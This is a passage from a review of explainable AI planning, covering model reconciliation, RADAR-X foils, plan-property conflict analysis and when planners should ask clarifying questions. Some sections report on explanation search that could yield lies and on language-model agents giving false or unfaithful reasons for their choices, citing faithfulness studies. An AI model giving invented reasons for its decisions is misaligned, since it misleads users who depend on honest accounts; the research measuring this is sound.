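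Chakraborti and colleagues' remedy is a longer explanation, after which the robot's plan remains optimal whatever else the user learns about the planner's model. For Fetch, the explanation is that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking lowers it. On the rover problems in their tests, finding such an explanation took more than half an hour, compared with less than two minutes for the smallest explanation.

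It is often reasonable for an explanation to leave out details. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. But length alone isn't enough to decide what to leave out, because several explanations can be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value them differently.

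The same search could also produce lies. If the corrections didn't have to match the planner's model, the program could look for any set of beliefs that made its plan seem optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues say this possibility raises significant ethical concerns.

The method also assumes that the user can work out the best plan once the model is right. With twenty stops, a dispatcher who agreed with the planner about every road still couldn't see why its order was best. Krarup and colleagues therefore distinguish between questions that arise because the user and planner have different models and questions that arise because a person's reasoning is limited. Correcting the model helps only with the first kind, while comparing the plan with the dispatcher's preferred route can help with both.

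### Guessing what the user believes

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the program had the user's model in PDDL. In practice, the program has to estimate that model. If the estimate is wrong, the program may explain something the user already knows and leave out something they don't know.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for every model in a set of candidates, so the planner doesn't have to know which one matches the user's. This is safer, but the explanation may have to include corrections that a particular user doesn't need. The work also cites studies in which people looking at maps understood model-reconciliation explanations and considered them necessary.

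A language model can also predict how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) presents a system that does this using the user's question and the robot's own data. Nobody has to write out the user's beliefs, but the prediction can be wrong.

Planning again with the foil avoids the problem almost entirely. Krarup and colleagues' program works without the user's model and requires only that the user and the planner use the same names for actions and objects.

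### When the planner's model is wrong

The planner's model in the delivery problem doesn't include the Thursday street market, which closes the road outside the bookshop. Model reconciliation can only move the user's model towards the planner's, so if the dispatcher objects to a Thursday plan, the explanation may be that the road is open. That is an accurate report of what the planner assumed, but it is false.

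Such an explanation can still be useful, since it shows the dispatcher which assumption to fix. A comparison of plans would help less here, because it might report that visiting the bookshop first adds five minutes without mentioning the road. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the user to negotiate a change to the planner's model in response, although their method doesn't make that change itself. In Krarup and colleagues' framework, the user may also conclude that the planner's model or reasoning is deficient and keep their own plan.

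*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can update either the person's model or the robot's. It starts when the person interrupts or does something that contradicts the robot's expectations. This suits a dispatcher who knows about the market, but a new dispatcher who doesn't know the town might accept the false correction, leaving both models wrong.

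### Partial foils in RADAR-X

RADAR-X extends the firefighting system RADAR with questions about specific alternatives. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, let the user enter a partial foil, which is a few actions in a certain order with the rest of the plan left open. A fire chief might want to:

- deploy small fire engines
- deploy big fire engines
- post on social media
- address the media in person.

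The planner's model contains two rules that the chief doesn't know. Deploying the small engines rules out deploying the big ones, and posting on social media rules out a separate address, because the press will pick up the news from the post.

RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of corrections to the chief's model that rules out every plan containing the whole foil. The rule about social media is enough, so the program reports only that rule and leaves out the engines. The explanation is short because it only has to rule out one foil. But if the chief drops the media address and asks again, the program will refuse again because of the engines.

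The system therefore also treats the foil as a sign of what the user wants, and offers three ways to find a better plan:

- **Nearest plan.** The planner pays a penalty for each action in the foil that it leaves out, so it keeps as many as it can. In the example it keeps the small engines and the media address.
- **Conflict sets.** The program lists the actions that can't go together, which are nogoods like those in MAPGEN. The chief drops one kind of engine and one way of informing the public.
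- **Largest achievable subsets.** The program lists every workable selection to which it can't add another action from the foil. There are four here, each with one kind of engine and one way of informing the public.

The nearest plan requires the least effort, but it may keep the actions the chief cares about least. The two lists let the chief decide, but computing them requires a search through subsets of the foil. A foil of four actions has 16 subsets, and a foil of ten has 1,024. For the four-action foil, each list took about 30 seconds to compute, and the explanation took 51 seconds.

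If a foil is possible but has a higher cost than the planner's plan, RADAR-X reports the extra cost and lets the chief insist on the foil anyway, since the chief may have reasons that aren't in the planner's model.

### What the RADAR-X study found

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations with 35 students on a simple delivery problem. The researchers withheld two facts from the description the students read. Each student chose a plan and then saw the system's suggestion, which was valid given those facts but invalid according to the description.

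Of the 35 students, 32 asked for an explanation. Twenty asked why the system had chosen its plan over all others and received both facts at once. The other 12 asked why it hadn't chosen their plan; they received one fact and could ask for the other.

Only 38% chose the question with an explicit foil, whereas Krarup and colleagues classified about 90% of free questions as contrastive. The studies measured different things, because even the general question has an implicit foil (every other plan), and Krarup and colleagues often had to infer the foil.

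Students who received the two facts one at a time accepted the plan in 83% of cases, compared with 42% for those who received them together. Facts may be easier to absorb one at a time, but the students chose their own questions, so the groups may have differed from the start. The counts behind the percentages are also unclear, since 42% of all 20 students isn't a whole number.

People can accept a plan without understanding it. It would take a separate test to show whether explanations help people reject bad plans. The study's foils were all complete plans, so it didn't test partial foils or the three ways of revising a plan.

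### When a language model gives the reason

These methods derive their answers from a domain model. A language-model agent that writes a plan itself usually has no such model for a program to query. If a traveller asks why it booked the train and not the flight, the agent generates a reason the same way it generated the plan. The reason may be false, for example if the agent says the flight was more expensive when it wasn't. Researchers call a reason unfaithful if it played no part in the choice, even if it is true.

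*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible reason is not evidence of what produced a decision. People can also give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, when an experimenter has secretly swapped it for the one they did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, saying that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs.

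The evidence is more favourable than that suggests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other language models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without it and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

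$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would score 33%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models don't.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, though anyone who trusted the stated principle would have expected the car to drive on.

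*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) comes closer to the question "why not that plan?" Small open models answered questions by choosing among short profiles, then named a fact as missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of these specific claims were wrong because the profile did contain the fact.

Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. If the stated reason had mattered, adding the fact should make the model choose that profile more often than adding an irrelevant sentence does. This happened reliably in only one of three experimental designs. In that design, when just one of the two additions changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. A traveller could try the same test by telling the agent that the flight is now cheaper and seeing whether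 the agent changes its choice.

None of these experiments involved plans. Studies of mazes do, but they examine the steps a model writes before its answer rather than a reason it gives afterwards. Researchers trained models on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check every step the models wrote. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that the models sometimes wrote a wrong route after a valid search, or a correct route after an invalid one. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such steps as thinking, adds that further training by reinforcement can improve the routes while the steps remain mostly invalid.

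A correct answer may be more likely to come with invalid steps when the problem is longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on school mathematics and found that the written steps were invalid for 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations, and for 32% with 23 operations. The models were specially trained, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial agents. Still, a user who receives a good plan shouldn't assume that the accompanying steps show how the model arrived at it.

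How much an explanation's faithfulness to the real cause of a choice matters depends on what the user wants to know. Planning again with a foil, the alternative the user asks about, shows what that alternative would cost according to the model, though not how the planner searched. A traveller who only wants to choose between a train and a flight can check the prices, whatever caused the agent's choice. Faithfulness matters more when the traveller wants to predict the agent's next booking or find out whether it favours one airline.

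### Putting a formal planner's answer into words

A language model can also handle the conversation while a formal planner supplies the reasons. In the planning tool that Fouilhé and colleagues built, one language model identifies what the user is asking, a formal program computes which goals stand in the way, and another language model puts the result into words. The model can also respond to follow-up requests, such as a request for a summary.

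In the study, 66 people used this conversational version, and 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received template answers. Their finished plans scored an average of 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the conversational group found its version significantly more helpful. It also asked half as many questions, although a single question could trigger several queries to the formal program.

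Users in a pilot had struggled to think of questions, so the program suggested up to three at a time. About 62% of the questions in the conversational version came from these suggestions. Being able to ask any question may therefore be less useful than it sounds, at least for people new to planning.

Errors can still enter when the user's question is translated for the planner and when the planner's answer is translated back. A foil becomes an extra constraint, and Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that adding a one-sentence constraint to standard problems roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models at writing either the plan or a formal description of the problem. Newer models probably do better, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 translated whole problems well for Rosa and colleagues. A program can also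 show the user how it interpreted the question before it plans, as RADAR-X does with spoken foils.

Errors the language model makes when putting the formal result into words are harder for the user to notice. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the worded explanations were correct, because judging a summarised explanation is difficult. If the formal program finds that a user must give up either of two activities and the language model mentions only one, the answer sounds complete and the user may cancel the wrong activity. Showing the formal result beside the explanation would let the user see the missing option.

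## How can a planner show which wishes conflict?

A user may like everything in a plan and still ask why it doesn't do one more thing. Often there isn't enough time, fuel or money for everything the user wants. Researchers call planning under such limits oversubscription planning, and the user has to decide what to give up.

Suppose the delivery van is electric and has only enough charge for 35 minutes of driving. The dispatcher has four wishes:

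- Medicine: the clinic gets its parcel by 9:20.
- School: the school gets its parcel.
- Bookshop: the bookshop gets its parcel.
- Return: the van finishes at the depot, where it can recharge.

The planner proposes driving to the clinic and then to the school. This takes exactly 35 minutes and meets the medicine and school wishes. The dispatcher asks why the van doesn't also go to the bookshop.

### Why one alternative plan isn't enough

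The planner could make a new plan that must include the bookshop and show it beside the original. It might return a trip to the bookshop and back, which takes 30 minutes but misses both the clinic and the school. The van could serve either the clinic or the school before the bookshop in the same 30 minutes, but the dispatcher could easily conclude from the new plan that serving the bookshop means giving up both.

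Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that an alternative plan may differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question. They therefore answer by describing what all the alternatives have in common. Here, every plan that serves the bookshop either misses the medicine deadline or leaves out the school.

Proving that wishes conflict takes more work than proving that they are compatible, because the program has to rule out every possible plan instead of finding one that satisfies them all.

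### Plan properties and dependencies

A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a whole plan, such as "the medicine arrives by 9:20". Let $\Pi$ be the set of all plans that stay within the limits, and $\Pi(p)$ the plans in it that have property $p$. If every plan with $p$ lacks $q$, then

$$\Pi(p) \cap \Pi(q) = \varnothing$$

The same idea works for groups of wishes. Every plan that meets all the wishes in group $A$ fails at least one in group $B$ exactly when no plan meets all the wishes in both groups. So the program only has to find the combinations of wishes that no plan can meet.

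The planner can also ignore any impossible combination that contains a smaller impossible one. The remaining combinations are the minimal unsolvable goal sets. No plan meets all the wishes in such a set, but if the user drops any one of them, some plan meets the rest. Each set is a nogood made up only of the user's wishes.

Wishes can also be about how the van makes its deliveries, such as avoiding a certain road or delivering one parcel before another. The program turns each of these wishes into an extra goal, so it can analyse them in the same way as deliveries.

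### Four wishes and 35 minutes

The van can meet any one of the dispatcher's wishes by itself. The combinations need at least this much driving:

| Wishes | Shortest drive | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, school | 35 min | Yes |
| Medicine, bookshop | 30 min | Yes |
| Medicine, return | 40 min | No |
| School, bookshop | 30 min | Yes |
| School, return | 20 min | Yes |
| Bookshop, return | 30 min | Yes |
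| Medicine, school, bookshop | 50 min | No |
| Medicine, school, return | 45 min | No |
| Medicine, bookshop, return | 45 min | No |
| School, bookshop, return | 45 min | No |
| All four | 60 min | No |

Six combinations are impossible, but three of them only add further wishes to medicine and return, which already conflict by themselves. That leaves three minimal sets:

- {medicine, return}
- {medicine, school, bookshop}
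- {school, bookshop, return}

To answer a question, the program looks for conflicting sets made up of the wish in the question and wishes that the current plan meets. If the dispatcher asks about the bookshop, the program finds the set {medicine, school, bookshop}, so adding the bookshop would mean giving up medicine or school. If the dispatcher asks why the van doesn't return to the depot, the answer is the medicine deadline. The set {school, bookshop, return} doesn't matter because the current plan already leaves out the bookshop.

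Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues find the sets by running a planner on one combination of wishes after another. Their program can start with all the wishes and remove one at a time until a plan exists, or start with none and add one at a time until no plan exists. In this example, it has to check 13 of the 16 combinations in either direction, counting the empty one.

One algorithm in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, avoids these repeated calls by exploring the reachable situations once and recording the largest combinations of wishes that can be achieved together. Any combination that doesn't fit inside one of these is impossible. With the cost limit set at three-quarters of the cost of achieving everything, this algorithm found all the conflicts in 745 of 1,517 benchmark problems, compared with 522 for the earlier method.

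### Why the list can explode

Each extra wish doubles the number of combinations, so twenty wishes have more than a million. The number of minimal conflicts can also grow exponentially. Suppose a van can serve any five of ten customers but never six. Each of the 210 possible groups of six customers is then a minimal conflict. If the van can serve any ten of twenty customers but never eleven, there are 167,960 minimal conflicts.

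In practice, the list of conflicts is often much shorter. In tests by Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, problems about moving passengers by lift had about five minimal conflicts on average, but one problem about a robot carrying balls between rooms had 3,060.

Some long lists of conflicts can be summarized briefly. In one card-game problem used by Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, the planner could finish any two of the four suits but no three, which gave four minimal conflicts. "You can finish only two suits" would convey all four. They thought a program should be able to find such summaries, but left this for later work.

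### The planning loop

Eifler and Hoffmann built this analysis into their tool for Smith's process of alternating between planning and deciding what to ask for. Each round has five steps:

1. The user selects the wishes that the next plan must meet.
2. The planner looks for a plan that meets them, and the tool shows which other wishes this plan happens to meet.
3. The user asks why the plan doesn't meet one of the remaining wishes.
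4. The tool lists the conflicts between that wish and the ones the plan meets.
5. The user adds or drops a wish, and the planner tries again.

After learning about the conflict over the bookshop, for example, the dispatcher might phone the school and find that its parcel can wait until tomorrow. The dispatcher then drops the school, adds the bookshop and gets a 30-minute plan, without having to tell the program how much each delivery is worth.

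In Eifler and Hoffmann's first trial, six planning researchers had to plan deliveries for two trucks with little fuel. There were 11 wishes, worth one to three points each, and ten minimal conflicts. Three participants could ask questions, and each reached 9 of the 14 available points, after about six rounds on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two averaged 8.5 points after all ten rounds.

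Six people are too few to show that the questions helped, but the trial exposed a flaw in the tool. Almost everyone began by selecting an impossible combination of wishes. The tool could only answer questions about an existing plan, so people couldn't ask why no plan was possible. Later versions can answer this by listing which of the selected wishes conflict.

### Better plans, or just better informed?

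In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues published a much larger study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited 100 online participants for each of three tasks and let half of them ask about conflicts. Participants had up to 30 minutes and earned a bonus for plans with more points.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Higher scores with explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon of errands and lifts | 13 | 25 | Yes, throughout |
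| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | Yes, from 15 minutes onwards |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

Explanations led to better plans in two of the three tasks. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three, including the rover task, where there was little sign of a benefit by the end. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether explanations improve plans.

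Experience may explain part of the rover result. Many participants had already used the tool for another task, and among people with access to explanations, these returning participants did better on the rover task than newcomers. Among returning participants, those with explanations scored higher than those without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison also somewhat favours the explanations. The researchers removed anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question, about a quarter of the newcomers, but had no equivalent way to filter the other group. People who ignore a tool's main feature may also put less effort into the task, so removing them probably raised the group's average. Because the researchers invited participants back for later tasks, the removals could have affected all three results.

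The control group received no explanations, so the study can't show whether a list of conflicts works better than a comparison with one alternative plan, which would take much less computation.

### Talking about conflicts

A list of conflicts doesn't directly show the user which wishes to drop. Dropping the school from the dispatcher's four wishes resolves two conflicts but leaves the one between medicine and return. A minimal correction set is a set of wishes whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no unnecessary removals. Here, every pair of wishes except school and bookshop is a minimal correction set, so the dispatcher has five to choose from.

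In 2025, researchers began to put a language model between the user and this analysis. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues) presented a first version, in which a formal program still computes the conflicts and corrections. *IPEXCO* (Eifler and Fouilhé) describes a platform that offers both a language-model interface and one with fixed questions.

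In the sample conversation, a user's wishes for an afternoon can't all be met because of three conflicts, one of which involves five wishes. The user asks whether any wish appears in all three, which is easier than comparing the lists by eye. The language model identifies the delivery of grandma's groceries and confirms that dropping it would resolve all three conflicts.

But the user asked about only one wish, so the conversation didn't cover other solutions. The parent could also keep the groceries by giving up both a friend's lift to the sports centre and the wish to shop before sports. A user who cares a lot about grandma might prefer that.

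In the 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues, users found conversation more helpful than fixed questions but didn't make significantly better plans. The task had 19 wishes, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets, and about one participant in seven in each group found the best possible combination. Both groups had access to the same kind of analysis, so the study compared only conversation with fixed questions, and its result doesn't contradict the gains in the 2022 study.

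People who asked more questions in the conversational version tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the version with fixed questions showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation helps people who use it actively. More capable or determined people may also both ask more questions and score higher. Half the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

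### Changing a limit instead of dropping a wish

A list of conflicts doesn't explain what causes them. One participant in an earlier version of the 2022 study wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*). In *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan note that telling users a solution exists if they drop some constraints isn't very informative. They propose suggesting changes to constraints instead.

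*Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, by Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, describes a planning program that explains a conflict between wishes by looking for the smallest loosening of a limit that would remove it. In their example, a rover can't upload both of its samples because the upload period is too short. The period would have to start three units of time earlier or end one unit later.

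For the dispatcher's conflicts, the smallest changes would be:

| Conflict | Extra driving time needed | Later medicine deadline needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, return | 5 min | No delay helps |
| Medicine, school, bookshop | 15 min | 5 min |
| School, bookshop, return | 10 min | No delay helps |

This gives the dispatcher a reason to phone the clinic. If the medicine can arrive at 9:25, the van can make all three deliveries in 35 minutes, though it still won't get back to the depot.

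The program considers only the changes that people specify, and there can be many. Even the small rover example has 25 possible upload periods. The program also can't determine which limits are negotiable in practice. A clinic might agree to wait five minutes, for example, but a battery's running time is a physical limit.

In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues extend the analysis of dependencies to planning under uncertainty, where the planner produces a policy that specifies what to do in each situation that might arise.

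### Wishes nobody mentioned

The analysis covers only the wishes on the list. Suppose the dispatcher has forgotten that the school needs its parcel by 9:30. The program will report that the medicine and school wishes are compatible, although a van that reaches the clinic by 9:20 can't reach the school until 9:35. The report is correct for the wishes as stated, but the dispatcher could easily take it to mean that the plan will work.

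Looking at the plan may prompt the dispatcher to add the missing deadline, but the large studies didn't test this. The researchers fixed the list of wishes so they could compute the conflicts in advance, and in the 2026 study participants couldn't see the plans. In real use, each new wish could require another long computation.

### Too many conflicts to read

MAPGEN's developers had to compress single nogoods that contained hundreds of constraints. Here each conflict is usually short because it contains only the user's wishes, but there may be hundreds of them. In the earlier version of the 2022 study, some participants who received no explanations said they would have liked to see all the conflicts. The researchers considered a full list unwieldy even for their small examples.

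Individual conflicts can also be confusing. Three participants weren't sure whether meeting one wish in a conflict meant losing just one of the others or all of them. According to the paper, it means all of them, which is true only in the sense that the user can't keep them all. Giving up any one wish is enough to resolve a minimal conflict. For a conflict among three wishes, an interface could avoid the confusion by displaying "you can have any two of these three".

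Showing only the conflicts that affect the current plan shortens the list. Leaving out more requires a guess about what the user cares about.

### When priorities change

Users may change their minds as they learn what they must give up for each wish. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues give the example of a wish that seems important until it turns out to rule out many others. The analysis remains valid when priorities change, because the conflicts don't depend on how much anyone values each wish. If the dispatcher decides that the bookshop matters more than the school, the three sets still apply.

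It is harder to tell whether the change is an improvement. The dispatcher may have realised that the school's parcel was never urgent, or grown tired of looking for a way to deliver it. The studies can't distinguish these cases because the points fixed everyone's priorities in advance.

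## When should the planner ask, and when should the user step in?

A dispatcher can start an exchange with the planner by asking why the van skips the bookshop. The planner can also start one by asking what the dispatcher wants or warning of a mistake. Each interruption takes the dispatcher's time, but a planner that never interrupts will sometimes carry out the wrong plan.

### Act, ask or do nothing

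In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out this trade-off for LookOut, a Microsoft email assistant. LookOut learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut read it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then create an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

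Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. Here is an example with invented values:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing still scores 0.5 when the user wants an appointment, because the user can create it by hand. If $g$ is the probability that the user wants one, the expected values are:

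$$\text{create: } g \qquad \text{do nothing: } 1 - 0.5g \qquad \text{ask: } 0.9$$

If LookOut can't ask the user, it should act when $g$ is above two-thirds. If it can ask, it should do nothing when $g$ is below 0.2, ask when $g$ is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when $g$ is above 0.9.

These thresholds depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the probability threshold for acting should then be higher. Questions are also more disruptive then. If the value of asking falls to 0.8, the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8.

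Horvitz also found that users wanted time to read a message before accepting help, and that longer messages needed more time, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message. When it couldn't identify a time for the meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. A planner can similarly settle the parts of a plan it has high confidence in and leave the others open.

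### A rule for planners

A planner that has received a request usually has to either go ahead or ask. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for choosing. Let $p$ be the chance that the planner has understood the request, $L$ the loss from carrying out a plan based on a misunderstanding, and $c$ the loss from asking. Let $q$ be the chance that the user, when asked, catches a misunderstanding.

If the planner goes ahead, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, the user pays $c$, and the planner still makes the mistake if the user doesn't catch it, so the expected loss is $c + (1-q)(1-p)L$. Asking is better when

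$$q(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose the town has two clinics and the dispatcher has written only "the clinic". Driving to the wrong one would waste 30 minutes, while dealing with a question would take 2.

| Chance the planner is right ($p$) | Chance the user catches an error ($q$) | Expected saving | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 min | Yes |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.5 min | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 min | No |

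In the last row, the error is as likely and as serious as in the first. Asking isn't worthwhile because the dispatcher misses half the errors even when asked, perhaps by clicking "OK" without reading the address. A clearer question, such as one that shows both clinics on a map, could raise $q$ enough to make asking worthwhile.

### What the rule leaves out

A user who is asked may overrule a planner that was right. If the dispatcher does this in 5% of the cases where the planner is right, and each mistake also wastes 30 minutes, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.35 minutes. That reduces the saving in the first row from 3 minutes to 1.65, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

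The burden of answering a question also changes over the day. The tenth question in an hour is probably more annoying than the first, and the user may answer it less carefully. Each question can therefore make later ones less useful, but the rule doesn't account for this because it is applied to each question separately.

Users may also notice a mistake without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. If the planner has only drawn a route on the screen, the dispatcher can change the clinic in seconds, so the planner can draw the more likely route without asking. Once the van has left, the same mistake wastes 30 minutes. REVOIR accounts for whether the user can still correct the mistake. It completed more tasks with fewer questions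 than several alternatives, including models fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions.

### Which question is worth asking?

The rule assumes there is only one possible question. Decision theory has a more general measure, the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be after an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to choose questions for language-model agents. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs $b$ about what the user wants, and let $b_y$ be its beliefs after the answer $y$. The value of a question is

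$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question whose value most outweighs the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. A language model estimates the beliefs and the probability of each answer.

The question that reduces uncertainty most may not improve the plan. Suppose a planner can't tell whether the dispatcher wants a short round to save fuel or to save the driver's time. The 35-minute round is best either way, so learning the reason wouldn't help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, though it also aims to ask only when the answer should help the agent use its tools. Uncertainty reduction is a reasonable proxy for a question's value when the remaining possibilities call for different actions.

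Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. Both had a setting that the researchers could tune for each task. Without tuning, the new method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also asked more questions when a correct answer was worth more. With a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correctly guessed animal, it kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

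It did worse when questions were expensive. These are the average scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the agent would have done better to ask none, so it must have overestimated how much the answers would help. The error may have come from its beliefs, since the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. Dong and colleagues also gave every question the same penalty, and they acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated.

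### Asking while building the plan

Users can also help with choices that come up during the search. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built a planner that asks an expert for advice when it can't tell which way to proceed. The planner breaks each task into smaller ones, and may have several ways to do so. To clear a block that has another on top, for instance, it could put the upper block on the table or stack it somewhere else. The expert might answer that the table is better whenever it has space. The planner stores this as a rule and applies it to similar choices later.

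To decide whether to ask, the planner:

1. Simulates a few steps with each method.
2. Scores the methods, with higher scores for shorter plans and fewer unmet goals. It adds a point for each stored preference in favour of a method and subtracts one for each against.
3. Converts the scores into probabilities $p_m$, one for each method $m$.
4. Calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and asks if it exceeds 0.5.

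$$H = \sum_m p_m \ln\frac{1}{p_m}$$

With two methods, the planner asks when the split is more even than about 80:20. For example, it asks at an even split, where the entropy is 0.69, but not at 90:10, where the entropy is 0.33.

The simulations have little influence on the probabilities in this formula. Suppose one method leads to a 10-action plan with 5 unmet goals and the other to a 20-action plan with 10 unmet goals. The first is far better, but the formula gives the methods probabilities of 54% and 46%, so the planner still asks. By contrast, if the expert prefers one of two otherwise equal methods and rejects the other, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The planner therefore tends to ask about each new kind of choice and then rely on the answer.

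Das and colleagues tested the planner on 12 sets of 10 or 20 problems, with ten minutes of running time. In every set, it solved more problems than the same planner with no preferences, with preferences supplied in advance, or asking questions at random moments. Its plans were also shorter on average. The preferences it had asked for changed its decision in 87% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77% for preferences supplied in advance. People who give advice beforehand have to guess which situations will arise, and some of their advice never matters. But the gap almost disappeared in a few sets.

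The researchers acted as the expert themselves. The results show that advice at the right moment can help a planner, but not whether ordinary users could give it or how many questions they would tolerate. The entropy test also ignores $L$ and $c$. It prompts a question when the choice between two methods is evenly split, even if both lead to equally good plans.

### When an answer comes too late

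Das and colleagues calculated that an early question should save more than a late one, because the planner makes fewer decisions without the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this effect in language-model agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They removed a piece of information from each request and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it would normally need. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measured only its value at each point.

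The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two columns are for short tasks that required software tools, and the last is for repairing code:

| Missing information supplied | Goal, tool tasks | Data source, tool tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
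| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal almost at once was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start used up a large share of them. In code repair, learning the goal late was still much better than never learning it, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Gulati and colleagues say in their abstract that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In the third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents usually failed even with complete instructions, and timing had little effect.

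Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions at any point during office work, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. In the tool tasks, questions that late would have lost most of their benefit. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in fewer sessions, 3% compared with 11%, although the models differ in many other ways. Newer models may time their questions better.

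### Help that nobody requested

When the person writes the plan, the planner has to decide whether to point out a problem. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes how the first version of RADAR did this for fire chiefs. It calculated landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. In the delivery problem, one landmark is that the van is at the clinic, because no plan can deliver the medicine otherwise. A landmark can also be a choice, such as needing either big or small fire engines to put out a small fire.

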